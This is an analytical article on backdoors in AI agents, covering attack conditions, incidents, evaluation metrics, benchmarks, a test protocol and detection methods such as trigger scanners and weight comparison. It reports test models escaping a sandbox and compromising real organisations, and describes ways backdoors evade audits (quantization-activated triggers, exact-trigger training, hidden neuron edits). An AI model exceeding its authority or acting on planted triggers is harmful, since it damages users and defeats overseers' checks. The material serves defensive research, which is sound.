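$$\big(I\wedge D\wedge T\wedge A\wedge W\wedge U\big)\;\wedge\;\big[(R_I\wedge R_T)\vee(R_S\wedge R_T)\vee R_P\big]$$

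Every route needs the six conditions in the first bracket: someone has planted a rule ($I$), it survives until needed ($D$), a trigger activates it ($T$), the agent has authority to act ($A$), something valuable lies within that authority ($W$), and containment and recovery fail ($U$). The second bracket describes how the attack reaches many agents. A popular model or plugin can distribute the rule ($R_I$), or shared memory can spread it after release ($R_S$). Either way, the trigger must also reach the agents ($R_T$). Alternatively, the agents can pass the attack to one another ($R_P$).

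A defender who can reliably remove any one of the first six conditions can therefore stop the attack. Stopping it by limiting its reach is harder, because the defender has to block the spread between agents and also block either the trigger or both ways of distributing the rule. Scanning every downloaded model addresses only $R_I$, so an attacker could still plant the rule through shared memory.

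Matsuoka grades the evidence for each step. Level A means researchers built and measured the attack in a controlled setting. Level B means a real system or released product showed the weakness, without proof of malice or wide occurrence. Level C means a confirmed malicious product or a real compromise, and Level D means conjecture. He puts Back-Reveal at Level A, and the later coding-agent experiment also fits that definition.

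The whole sequence reaches Level C only when one real case includes every step. Separate incidents that each show a single step establish only that each step is possible. Matsuoka found no case that included them all. He also found no public forensic confirmation of a backdoor learned in the weights of any released model, which is the more basic gap in the record. Both findings cover only the sources he reviewed, up to 5 August 2026, and are not estimates of how common such backdoors are.

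### Real incidents without a backdoor

Agents and model files have done real damage by means other than backdoors, and Matsuoka treats these incidents separately. Some involve ordinary malware. JFrog, a software-security company, reported about 100 harmful models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, and documented one that gave an attacker remote control of a computer as soon as someone loaded the file. Another study checked 98,380 public "skills" (add-ons for agents), confirmed that 157 were malicious, and attributed just over half of those to a single actor.

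Other malware has used agents. In August 2025, attackers compromised Nx, a widely used software package, and their code ran coding assistants already installed on victims' computers to help find sensitive files. The assistants had no backdoor, and the malware used the access they already had. In May 2026, malware in about 323 packages wrote entries into the settings of coding agents and editors so that it ran again whenever a session started. This comes close to a backdoor in configuration, but the malware was ordinary code with no concealed trigger.

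Planted instructions have caused less documented damage. In July 2025, an attacker used a leaked access token to put an instruction into an official release of Amazon's coding extension. The instruction was for the agent to delete local files and cloud resources, and only a syntax error prevented it from running. Researchers also found a flaw, EchoLeak, in a commercial assistant that allowed text in an email to make the assistant send out private data. The provider fixed it, and Matsuoka found no known case of anyone exploiting it against customers.

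The most serious intrusions came from agents that exceeded their authority. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some safeguards switched off. The models escaped the test network and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions over five days. Nobody had planted a backdoor or supplied a trigger. OpenAI says the models pursued a narrow test goal to an extreme.

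Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which models had compromised real organisations. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. The package stole credentials from one system, which the model used to gain further access. The incident included most steps of a covert attack, but the cause was a test network left open to the internet and a misleading description of what was real.

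### Does the absence of cases mean the risk is low?

This record can be read as evidence that backdoors in agents pose little risk at present. An attacker who wants passwords can put malware in a package, which is more reliable than training a model, persuading people to adopt it and hoping they give it the right tools. Investigators have found other kinds of malicious models, skills and packages, so people are evidently looking. If many published models contained active backdoors, someone would probably have found one.

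Investigators might also have trouble recognising a case. A log of an agent sending out a password is as consistent with prompt injection, a common weakness, as with a backdoor. In US government tests that Matsuoka cites, DeepSeek R1-0528, an ordinary released model, tried to send credentials to an attacker in 37 per cent of the relevant runs after reading injected instructions. Even open intrusions can go unnoticed. Two of the organisations that Anthropic contacted had not detected the activity on their systems.

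AgentQ gives another reason to doubt audits of published model files, because a backdoor can stay inactive until the model is compressed. People who run models on their own computers usually compress them first through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Many slightly different weights round to the same compressed value, so an attacker can adjust the published weights to make the original model behave well without changing the compressed version. Liu and Yan tested models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. Before compression, none of the triggered test inputs produced the malicious behaviour, so an auditor who tested the original file with the exact trigger could still find nothing. After compression, the attack success rate was 76 to 100 per cent, counting the most successful of three compression formats for each model and task.

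The two readings differ mainly in the assumed probability, $d$, that investigators would recognise a backdoor in use. Finding no case multiplies the odds that one exists by $1-d$. If $d$ is 90 per cent, the odds fall to a tenth of what they were, but if $d$ is 10 per cent, they barely change.

The value of $d$ surely depends on the type of harm. If a popular model uploaded credentials on every request, thousands of users would have network records of the same strange destination, and somebody would probably notice. The lack of such a report is fair evidence that no widely used model has been doing this openly. It is much weaker evidence against a backdoor whose trigger date has not arrived, or one that targets a single company or steers shoppers towards a brand they might have bought anyway.

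## How can an evaluation tell a corrupted decision from a bad output?

A count of failed tasks will reveal a backdoor that makes an agent fail, but a corrupted decision may leave that count unchanged or even lower it. This happened with the shopping agent that Yang and colleagues trained to search for one brand of sneakers. The table compares four versions of the agent on 100 requests for sneakers. The purchase score, out of 100, rates how well the result meets the request.

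| Added to the training data | Orders completed | Purchase score | Target behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 65.36 | 0% |
| 50 harmless records | 84% | 61.78 | 0% |
| 10 poisoned records | 91% | 64.15 | 51% |
| 50 poisoned records | 94% | 48.33 | 100% |

With 50 poisoned records, the agent's completion rate was eight points higher than the original's, although the backdoor controlled its choice every time. The rise could be chance in a test of this size, but the completion rate gives no sign of a fault, whereas the purchase score fell by 17 points. Yang and colleagues explain that the brand may not offer the requested size or colour, so the agent buys a worse match or clicks back and forth until it runs out of turns.

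The purchase score is an unreliable warning of a backdoor. With 10 poisoned records, half of the runs showed the target behaviour, yet the score was almost as high as the original agent's. A low score doesn't prove that there is a backdoor either. When the trigger was in the search results, adding 50 harmless records lowered the score from 64.47 to 54.76. The trajectory is much clearer evidence, since the agent's search included a brand name that the customer had not mentioned.

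### Counting steps, runs and tools

A step-level rate is the share of steps in which the agent does what the attacker wants, and a run-level rate is the share of runs in which it does so at least once. The two can be far apart. If an agent takes a forbidden action in 2 per cent of its steps, and the steps are independent, the share of 30-step runs with at least one such action is

$$1-0.98^{30}\approx 45\%$$

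For a stolen password, the run-level rate is the one that matters, because a single upload is enough to leak it. The step-level rate helps locate the fault.

*Automated Trajectory Evaluation for Mobile Agents via Step-Level Consequence Reasoning and Aggregation* (2026) describes CRATE-S, a method that judges both the individual steps and the whole runs of agents that operate a phone. A model is given each screen and the action the agent took there, infers the consequence, and labels the step as risky or not. It then examines all the steps together and gives the run one verdict. CRATE-S leaves out the user's request so that it judges safety separately from the task. That suits detecting a deletion or a leak, but it would probably miss the sneaker backdoor, because searching for a brand is wrong only when the customer didn't ask for that brand.

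The unit of counting also matters for tools. Yang and colleagues' translation agent has two rates: the share of runs that call the attacker's tool at least once, and the share that call only that tool. If the agent uses only the attacker's tool in six of ten runs, combines it with another tool in two, and avoids it in two, the rates are 80 and 60 per cent. The 80 per cent rate is the right one for a leak, while the 60 per cent rate measures how often the backdoor controlled the entire choice of tools.

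The experiment doesn't quite provide a fair comparison for either rate. Yang and colleagues trained their clean agent on 80 translation records, none of which used the attacker's tool. An agent trained on equal numbers of records for all three tools would presumably choose each about a third of the time. At the lowest poisoning rate, 20 records used the attacker's tool and 30 used each of the other two. Part of any increase over the clean agent may therefore come from ordinary exposure to a suitable tool during training.

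### Resistance or incompetence?

Some actions, such as uploading a user's credentials, serve no purpose in the task. If a high share of runs contain such an action, the result is easy to interpret. A low share is harder, because the agent may have resisted the attack or may have been too weak to get as far as the action.

*AgentTrap* (2026), a test of agents that use third-party add-ons, counts an attack as blocked only if the agent or its software refused, warned, cleaned the input or prevented the harm after reaching the malicious part. Runs in which the agent stopped early or took another path go into a separate category and earn no credit for safety.

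*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows why this category is needed. It planted a backdoor in the instructions of agents based on 13 models. Mixtral-8x7B called the attacker's tool in 4.75 per cent of runs, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 17.5 per cent. Claude's higher rate is still the better evidence of resistance, because Claude completed all of its ordinary tasks when there was no attack, while Mixtral completed none.

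A tester also needs a record of what each action did. *AgentCanary* (2026) combines the agent's messages and tool calls with records from the computer, including file changes, new processes and network traffic. The tester can then check whether data left the machine. That check would expose the credential uploads in Pallakonda and colleagues' experiment, even though the agent never mentioned them in its replies.

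### Runs that succeed and do harm

If a study reports the attack success rate and the task success rate for the same triggered runs, simple arithmetic gives the smallest possible share that counts as both:

$$\text{both}\;\geq\;\text{attack success}+\text{task success}-100\%$$

In *BackdoorAgent*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the target behaviour, a destructive action such as deleting a database, in 86.5 per cent of coding runs under one memory attack. It completed 85.4 per cent of its tasks in those attacked runs, compared with 75.8 per cent without the attack. At least 71.9 per cent of the attacked runs must therefore have included the destructive action and still passed. Unit tests decided whether a task was complete, and such tests normally check only the code they run, not the agent's other actions.

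The same calculation gives a strange result for driving. Under one planning attack, Qwen2.5-72B drove unsafely in 97.3 per cent of runs and passed the safety check in 46.3 per cent, so at least 43.6 per cent of runs would have to be both unsafe and safe. Either the check doesn't cover the manoeuvre the attacker wanted, or the two figures come from different runs. *BackdoorAgent* describes them as coming from the same runs, but many of its attack success rates for driving are multiples of 1/41 and many of its accuracy figures are multiples of 1/159, which suggests different sets of runs. The calculated overlaps are valid only if the figures do come from the same runs.

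### Lost return and physical harm

The usual measure of a reinforcement-learning agent's performance is its return, the total reward in an episode. Rathbun and colleagues report the ratio of a backdoored agent's return without the trigger to a clean agent's return. This ratio tests whether the backdoor is hidden, but it doesn't measure how much harm the backdoor can do. To measure harm, a tester has to compare the backdoored agent's return with and without the trigger. Kiourti and colleagues made this kind of comparison in Breakout by timing how long their agents survived.

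Small losses of return are often no larger than the random variation between training runs. In the Safety Car environment, agents backdoored with SleeperNets earned 96.5 per cent of a clean agent's return, with a standard deviation of 25.4 percentage points across runs, so the 3.5 per cent loss could easily be chance. The ratio is also capped at 100 per cent, which hides cases where the backdoored agent earned more than the clean one.

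Return can also rise while physical danger increases. The PNAct robots earned more reward after the trigger because they stopped avoiding hazards. An evaluation therefore needs to count collisions, entries into forbidden areas and excessive force separately. Recording severity also helps, since a light touch and a full-speed crash would otherwise each count as one violation.

### What would a clean agent have done?

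A clean agent can also show the target behaviour. In Yang and colleagues' tests with the trigger in the search results, one clean agent bought the attacker's brand in 9 per cent of cases, and another, trained on 50 extra harmless records, did so in 7 per cent.

According to an appendix to the study, the researchers chose requests for which clean agents would not pick the brand. That is hard to reconcile with the 9 per cent, though clean agents could produce it if their choices vary from run to run. Either way, a tester should measure the baseline in the same experiment rather than assume it is zero.

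Baselines matter even more when an evaluation looks for any fault in a trajectory. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on airline and retail tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service test that Boisvert and colleagues also used. Nobody had planted a backdoor. The benchmark recorded a success if the agent reached the right result, but 27 to 78 per cent of these successes contained a procedural violation.

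Four of the checks behind that figure concern procedure: whether the agent followed the rules, described them correctly, made claims that matched its actions, and reported data accurately. Two others concern the user's wishes and questions, so a "corrupt success" can be as minor as an unanswered question. GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own, although the researchers examined 131 cases by hand.

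Even if the true rates of ordinary violations are lower, they would hide a rare backdoor. Suppose half of an ordinary agent's successful runs contain some violation. A backdoor that adds a malicious act to 2 per cent of runs can raise the share with a violation to 52 per cent at most, which looks like normal variation. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to count that particular act or compare each run with a matching one.

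### The same task with and without the trigger

*BackdoorAgent* supplies the basic idea for paired testing by defining two trajectories for one request, a clean one and one with the trigger inserted at a chosen step. To turn this into a test, the tester saves the starting state, including files, accounts and memory, and runs the task without the trigger. The tester then restores that state, adds the trigger and runs the task again.

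An evaluation can run the agent on the same task with and without the trigger, then compare the two runs action by action until they differ. After that point the agent receives different observations in each run, so later differences are consequences of the first and shouldn't count as separate corrupted decisions. Language models also vary between identical runs, so the test needs some pairs in which neither run has the trigger. If a fifth of those pairs differ in their first search, seeing the same in a quarter of triggered pairs is weak evidence that the trigger changed the decision. The test also needs some pairs in which harmless text or a harmless object replaces the trigger.

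With a clean agent available as well, the trigger's effect on the target behaviour is

$$\Delta=\big[P_B(1)-P_B(0)\big]-\big[P_C(1)-P_C(0)\big]$$

The backdoor's effect is the increase in the backdoored agent's rate of target behaviour when the trigger is present, minus the same increase for a clean agent. For the request trigger with 50 poisoned records, the backdoored agent showed the target behaviour in 100 per cent of runs with the trigger and 0.5 per cent without it. The clean agent's rate was zero in both cases, so the effect is 99.5 percentage points. These figures come from different sets of requests, however, so the runs are not paired.

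Pairing is harder when the trigger is also the target. If a tester removes the attacker's brand from the search results, the agent can't buy it, so a difference between the runs isn't evidence of a backdoor. One solution is to swap the brand names on two listings and change nothing else. If the agent's choice follows the name rather than the better match, the name determines the choice. Testers should also run a clean agent on the same listings, because some clean models may prefer well-known brands too.

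### What a recorded episode leaves out

Some published success rates measure choices without letting the agent live with the results. The rates for SleeperNets, which Rathbun and colleagues measured by adding the trigger to recorded clean episodes, are an example:

$$\text{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{clean}}}\big[\pi(a_{\text{target}}\mid\delta(s))\big]$$

where $d_{\text{clean}}$ is the collection of states from the ordinary episode and $\delta(s)$ is state $s$ with the trigger added. This is a good test of whether the agent has learned the link between trigger and action. But in a real run, the first target action would change the next state. A car that moves right at the wrong moment may leave the road, and the recorded episode contains no such situation.

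A backdoor's success rate doesn't measure whether the agent recovers, whether the backdoor keeps working in unfamiliar states, or how much damage one brief trigger causes. In a continuing test, the evaluator shows the agent the trigger once per episode, varying when it appears and how long it lasts, and lets the agent act until the episode ends. In such a test, two backdoors that both have a 100 per cent success rate could differ greatly in the harm they cause.

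The test also has to run for long enough. *BackdoorAgent* stops each run after a fixed number of steps if the agent hasn't finished, so it can't count anything that would have happened later. For an agent with memory, even stopping at the end of the task is too early, because the agent may act on a poisoned note many sessions later. Reporting the delay between the trigger and the first target action would at least show whether most effects occur close to the cutoff.

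### Accidental activation and chance

Yang and colleagues gave their backdoored agents 200 requests that did not mention sneakers. Each agent bought the attacker's brand only once or twice (0.5 to 1 per cent of cases), and all of these purchases came from requests about shoes. An average over random requests can therefore make a backdoor look more precise than it is, because most requests are unlike the trigger. Tests for accidental activation should include near misses, such as the blue bins and grey mailboxes that Jiao and colleagues used in their driving experiments.

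A small test can also miss rare activations. If the true rate is 1 per cent, 200 independent requests will produce none about 13 per cent of the time. When a test finds no activations in $n$ runs, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about $3/n$. Two hundred clean runs can rule out rates above 1.5 per cent, but ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000 clean runs.

Results also vary by chance between training runs. Rathbun and colleagues trained each agent with three random seeds (starting points for the random numbers used in training) and reported the better result from two reward settings. TrojDRL's average success rate in Car Racing was 73.0 per cent, with a standard deviation of 46.7. Two agents at 100 per cent and one at about 19 would produce those figures. If that is what happened, no agent scored near the average, and an attacker could release one of the two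 that worked. The result for each seed is more informative than the average.

Repeated runs don't make up for a small number of tasks. Cao and colleagues ran each model on each task four times. GPT-5 succeeded in 79 per cent of its retail runs. If every run had the same independent chance of success, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all four runs on about 39 per cent of tasks, but it did so on 58 per cent. Success and failure cluster by task, so four runs of one task provide less information than one run of each of four tasks.

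### What agent-safety benchmarks can show

The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) finds that most security benchmarks for agents are about prompt injection, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) and adversarial attacks. *Agent Security Bench* is unusual in including a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues put poisoned examples of plans in the agent's hidden instructions and a trigger phrase in the user's request. The attack succeeds if the agent calls the attacker's tool.

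The attack succeeded in every run with GPT-4o and in an average of 42 per cent of runs across the 13 models, all of which are now old. The rates are all multiples of 0.25 per cent, which fits 400 runs per model. Those runs share only ten user tasks, two for each of five agents, so they cover a narrower range of situations than 400 different tasks would.

The tools are simulations that take no parameters and always return the same reply. This makes results easy to reproduce, but the test can't measure what data an agent would have sent or whether it could have repaired the damage. A model's attack success rate also depends on small details of its instructions, so a single rate describes the model only with the instructions tested. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled the steps in the example plans as a defence, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 17.5 to 93.5 per cent, while GPT-4o mini's fell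 from 95.5 to 39.8.

The benchmark's "benign performance" measure is also ambiguous, because it is defined both as success on the original task when the request contains no trigger and as success when the trigger is present. GPT-4o scored 77.75 per cent on this measure, close to the 79 per cent it scored with no attack. Under the first definition, that would mean the backdoor stays hidden in ordinary use, but under the second it would mean the agent finishes the user's job while obeying the attacker.

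Zhang and colleagues also compute a single score by multiplying the ordinary success rate by one minus the attack success rate, averaged over all types of attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 43.6 and GPT-4o gets 28.1. If the score used only the backdoor results, they would get 82.5 and 0. A developer worried about backdoors would learn much more from the separate rates.

Testers can adapt other benchmarks by changing where the malicious instruction enters. AgentDojo normally puts it in emails, calendar entries or web pages that the agent reads. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) reports tests that put it in the chat template instead, a file that arranges a conversation into the form a model expects. The tests kept AgentDojo's banking, office, messaging and travel tasks, and also used *Agent Security Bench*, for a total of 3,868 runs across the two benchmarks. They also checked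 whether a defence designed to mark untrusted material from the environment helps when the instruction is in the template.

These tests cannot show that a downloaded model is free of an unknown backdoor in its weights, because they use a rule that the evaluators planted and the trigger for that rule. A model with a different trigger would behave normally throughout and might get an excellent score.

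### Benchmarks that score the whole trajectory

Several benchmarks from 2026 offer better ways to score an agent's steps. *OpenClawBench* (2026) contains 31,264 runs by agents based on six models, with labels for whether something went wrong, where it began, how severe it was and whether the agent could recover. The label for where a fault began is especially useful for backdoors, because a tester can check whether faults regularly begin just after the trigger. The automatic labels matched human labels in 93.3 per cent of a sample of runs, but the 6.7 per cent disagreement is large compared with a backdoor that acts in 1 per cent of runs.

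*ClawTrack* (2026) scores the quality of an agent's reasoning at each step. It also describes Claw-Eval, which adds audit logs and snapshots of the environment to the record of a run to find violations that aren't visible in the final output. *GroundEval* (2026) instead scores only what an outsider can observe, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision. For a backdoor with a known target, observable actions are the safer basis for a score. The written reasoning may help explain a corrupted choice, but a choice can be corrupted even if the reasoning shows no sign of it.

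An evaluation that checks an agent's actions can still miss a backdoor if it judges each run separately. *GroundEval* cites TRAJECT-Bench, which checks whether an agent chose suitable tools, gave them correct arguments and used them in a workable order. Yang and colleagues' translation agent could pass all three checks in every run, because the attacker's chosen tool is suitable. The fault would appear only in the pattern of choices across many runs.

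### A test protocol

The following protocol combines these points and is not a published standard. It is for a tester who knows the trigger or has planted one to test a defence.

1. Before the test, define the target behaviour, the forbidden actions and the unit of counting. Decide how long each run will continue after the trigger.
2. Choose many different tasks and save the starting state of each. Run the suspect agent and a clean one from that state, with the trigger, without it and with a harmless substitute. If the trigger is also the target, swap labels between the options.
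3. Use the same harness, tools and memory system as the planned deployment, inside a sandbox. Let the agent's actions change what happens next, vary the moment at which the trigger appears, and include later sessions if the agent has memory.
4. Record file changes, network traffic and physical movements separately from the agent's own account.
5. Report task success, quality of the result, target behaviour per step and per run, forbidden actions, lost return and safety violations as separate figures. Give the share of runs that were both successful and corrupted, and the share that never reached the trigger.
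6. Test ordinary requests and near misses for accidental activation, with about 3,000 ordinary runs if the aim is to rule out a rate of one in a thousand.
7. If the test involves training agents, train each version with several seeds and publish every result, including the failures.

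## Can a backdoor be found before the agent is deployed?

Someone who downloads a model usually doesn't know whether it has a backdoor or what would trigger it. They can run the agent many times, hoping the trigger comes up, search for the trigger, inspect the weights, or train the model further to try to remove any backdoor.

### How many test runs would it take?

Suppose the trigger appears by chance in a share $p$ of realistic test runs. The probability that $n$ independent runs include it at least once is

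$$P=1-(1-p)^n$$

If the chance $p$ that a run meets the trigger is one in 10,000, then 10,000 runs have only a 63 per cent chance of meeting it at least once. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 30,000 runs. At ten minutes each, that is 5,000 hours of computing, or about two days on a hundred machines. But the tester also has to recognise the target behaviour. If a reviewer would notice a biased purchase only one time in ten, the number of runs needed rises to about 300,000.

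A secret trigger may never occur during testing. Researchers often use a trigger five tokens long in test models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about $3\times10^{22}$ sequences of that length, and a tester who tried a million of them every second would need about a billion years to try them all. A date is much easier to find, because running the agent once for each day of the next ten years takes about 3,650 runs. But if the trigger combines a date with one of 20 tools and one of 100 topics, the tester has more than seven million combinations to try.

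Even a test that includes the trigger can fail to deliver it to the model, because the surrounding software often cuts long conversations to make them fit. *Are we guarding against backdoors or failing to notice them*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that when the software cut the oldest text, a trigger at the start reached the model in 21 per cent of tests and one at the end in 94 per cent. In the remaining tests, the backdoor seemed to have failed, but the model had never received the trigger.

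Testers also need to check the version that will be deployed, because AgentQ's backdoors become active only after compression, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning the model activates the backdoor.

### Searching for the trigger

*PolicyCleanse* (2022), an early method for finding backdoors in reinforcement-learning agents, deals with two-player games like those in BACKDOORL. In these games, a backdoored agent's accumulated reward drops sharply soon after the trigger, so the method searches for opponent moves that cause such a drop. It suits backdoors that make the agent lose, but would probably miss PNAct's, which raises the robot's reward.

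Triggers are hard to find in language models because many harmless phrases also change what the model does. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, another LessWrong post, gives the example of a short instruction to answer in Spanish, which switches the model's behaviour much as a trigger would. A search for any phrase that changes behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, so a defender who doesn't know the attacker's objective can't find it.

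Microsoft's scanner is evidence that at least one kind of backdoor leaves a trace. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes three signals that the scanner uses.

The most useful one is memorisation. Given only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, a poisoned model often generated complete poisoned training examples, including the trigger. It reproduced these examples more closely than the clean ones, and in greater variety.

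Another signal is a change in how the model processes its input. Attention weights measure how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a new one. In a poisoned model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt hardly attends to them. The output also becomes less random, which lowers its entropy. Entropy is 3 bits when eight next words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain.

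The last signal is that triggers are fuzzy. In the smallest model, a single one of the trigger's five tokens activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that words other than the original trigger produced harmful replies. A scanner can therefore succeed with only part of the trigger, which makes the search far smaller than in the billion-year calculation.

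### How the scanner works and what it found

The scanner first collects 510 outputs from the model, using different settings for randomness. It looks for strings that recur across them, much as biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA, and cuts these strings into short candidates. It then places each candidate $x$ in front of a few ordinary questions $p$ and calculates

$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

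$P$ is the set of questions. $A$ is the average attention from the question's tokens to the candidate, and $H$ is mainly the average entropy of the model's output. $D$ measures how likely the model is, with the candidate present, to write what it would have written without it. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set the balance between the terms. A real trigger should make all three terms low, so the scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest totals and checks whether any changes the model's output enough to count as a detection. None of these steps involves further training.

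Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion weights. The trigger made 41 of them output a fixed hostile sentence and the other six write insecure code.

| Model | Target behaviour | Backdoored models | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | Fixed sentence | 6 | 5 |
| Distill-Qwen 1.5B | Fixed sentence | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed sentence | 12 | 12 |
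| Llama 3.1 8B | Fixed sentence | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed sentence | 3 | 3 |
| Two models from Hugging Face | Fixed sentence | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner found 88 per cent of the fixed-sentence backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. When it missed a backdoor, either the recurring strings did not contain the trigger or the scanner ranked the trigger below the top ten. It outperformed two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on every model where the researchers could compare them. ICLScan had to be given the target behaviour in advance to find any of these backdoors.

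All 41 fixed-sentence models had the same trigger and the same target sentence, though the experiment varied the model, the training method and the random seed. The detection rate therefore measures how reliably the scanner finds that backdoor and is little evidence about others. One of the five successes with insecure code is also uncertain. The scanner produced a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat it as a fuzzy trigger, but it might instead make any version of the model write worse code. Testing the phrase on the clean original would help to settle this.

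Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. If the true rate were 20 per cent, a test of this size would produce no false alarms about one time in 18. Even a much lower rate matters on a site with many models. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88 per cent of these but also flags 1 per cent of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 backdoored ones and 999 clean ones, so only 8 per cent of its alarms would be correct. But the scanner returns a candidate trigger with each alarm, which a person can investigate.

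Microsoft lists further limits. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always leads to the same reply, and it may miss triggers that a developer planted to identify a model as its own. The tests covered only language models, so they provide no evidence about robot arms or driving systems that work from camera images.

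### Would the scanner work on an agent?

Neither of the scanner's test tasks involved an agent that takes actions. Some malicious actions are nearly as fixed as a sentence. The coding agent in *SilentCall* always uploads credentials with the same kind of command, so its trigger would presumably make the output less random in much the same way. The sneaker-buying agent is a harder case because the customer's size and colour still affect its search, and its later choices depend on the products it finds. The attention pattern and the drop in randomness may therefore both be weak. The results for insecure code are encouraging because that output also varies, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker signals there and tested only six models.

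The final check is a larger problem. For fixed sentences, the scanner measures how similar the model's replies to 24 different questions become. For code, it runs a program that finds security flaws and raises an alarm if the share of flawed code at least doubles. A scanner for agents would need a comparable score for harmful actions, and its designer would have to decide which actions to look for. A score based on credential uploads would not detect biased purchases. The scanner can search for a trigger without knowing the target behaviour, but confirming a varied behaviour still requires some idea of what it is.

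The scanner would also have to recreate the agent's environment. It puts each candidate trigger before a plain question, which would not activate a backdoor that depends on a tool's result, as in *Kerkoporta*, or on several triggers in order, as in *Chain-of-Trigger*. *Lethe* (2025) lists other attacks that split a trigger across parts of a prompt or turns of a conversation, or that use a writing style instead of fixed words.

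An attacker can also weaken the signals deliberately. Bullwinkel and colleagues expect that extra training on near misses could make a backdoor respond only to its exact trigger, so defenders could no longer exploit its fuzziness. Some attackers already train this way to prevent accidental activation, using examples such as the harmless twins in *Kerkoporta* and the blue bins in BALD.

### A backdoor without training data

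Searching a model for memorised poisoned examples works only if the attacker trained the model on some. In November 2026, Microsoft presented Lazarus, a method that edits a model's stored weights directly. It changes neurons that are almost never active in ordinary use so that they detect a trigger and force the model to write a command. Changing fewer than ten neurons can be enough. Lazarus uses no poisoned examples, so the model has not memorised any that a search could recover.

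TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'* describes a trial on an agent with 8 billion weights that was repairing a web server. By this account, a researcher changed ten neurons, and the agent worked normally for three turns. When the server then returned a common connection error, the agent issued a command to download and run an external program.

To plant this backdoor, an attacker needs write access to the stored weights and enough computing power to run the model. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* notes that a stolen account or a compromised storage system could provide that access, so a company that trained its own model is exposed too. The attacker may not need much expertise, since Microsoft credits Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, with discovering most of the method on its own. Microsoft has not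 seen anyone use Lazarus in a real attack.

### Comparing the weights with the original

An edit of this kind is easy to find if the tester has the original model. In its simplest form, the comparison measures how far each neuron's weights have moved:

$$\Delta_i=\lVert w_i^{\text{suspect}}-w_i^{\text{original}}\rVert$$

Here $w_i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s weights. If the model is supposed to be an exact copy, every $\Delta_i$ should be zero, and any other value is a warning sign. If someone has legitimately fine-tuned the model, most values will be small but not zero. According to Microsoft, ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while an implanted backdoor tends to change a few of them by a large amount.

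The same reasoning suggests that comparing weights will be much less useful against most of the other backdoors described here. An attacker who plants a backdoor by fine-tuning also changes many weights, so the result may look like any other fine-tuned model. Weight comparison and Microsoft's earlier scanner would therefore tend to find different backdoors. An attacker could perhaps evade both by editing a few neurons and then fine-tuning the whole model to hide the edit, if the edit survived the fine-tuning.

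Without the original weights, the tester has to judge whether any of the model's weights look strange. Microsoft found that advanced AI agents can spot such edits when asked to look. But Dimitris Papailiopoulos, the principal researcher on Lazarus, told Help Net Security that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe", and that reliable detection requires comparison with the original weights.

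In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, criticised the recommendation because Microsoft's article gave no operational detection rates, false-alarm rates or costs for AI auditors. He added that catching experimental edits doesn't establish that an auditor would catch an edit designed to evade it. Microsoft states in its brief summary of the research that the auditors can identify the edits, but gives no rates. Without them, a buyer can't tell how far to trust a clean audit. Microsoft itself advises model-sharing sites to warn users that passing an audit does not guarantee safe behaviour.

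The Russian-language article *Microsoft научилась прятать бэкдор в 10 нейронах* (2026) reports that Microsoft is also working on cryptographic signatures for models. A signature lets a buyer check whether a file has changed since the developer signed it, but it doesn't reveal a backdoor that was already there.

### When there is no clean original

A buyer often has a fine-tuned model and nothing suitable to compare it with. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, make a substitute. They take a public model that they assume to be clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the substitute learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not the hidden one.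 The researchers then give both models a new prompt $x$ and add up the differences across layers:

$$s(x)=\sum_{\ell}\Big(1-\cos\big(h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x),\,h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\Big)$$

Here $h_\ell(x)$ is the vector of activations at layer $\ell$, and the cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A high score means the suspect is doing something the substitute never learned. The tester doesn't have to guess the trigger exactly, because prompts with a related meaning also tend to score higher.

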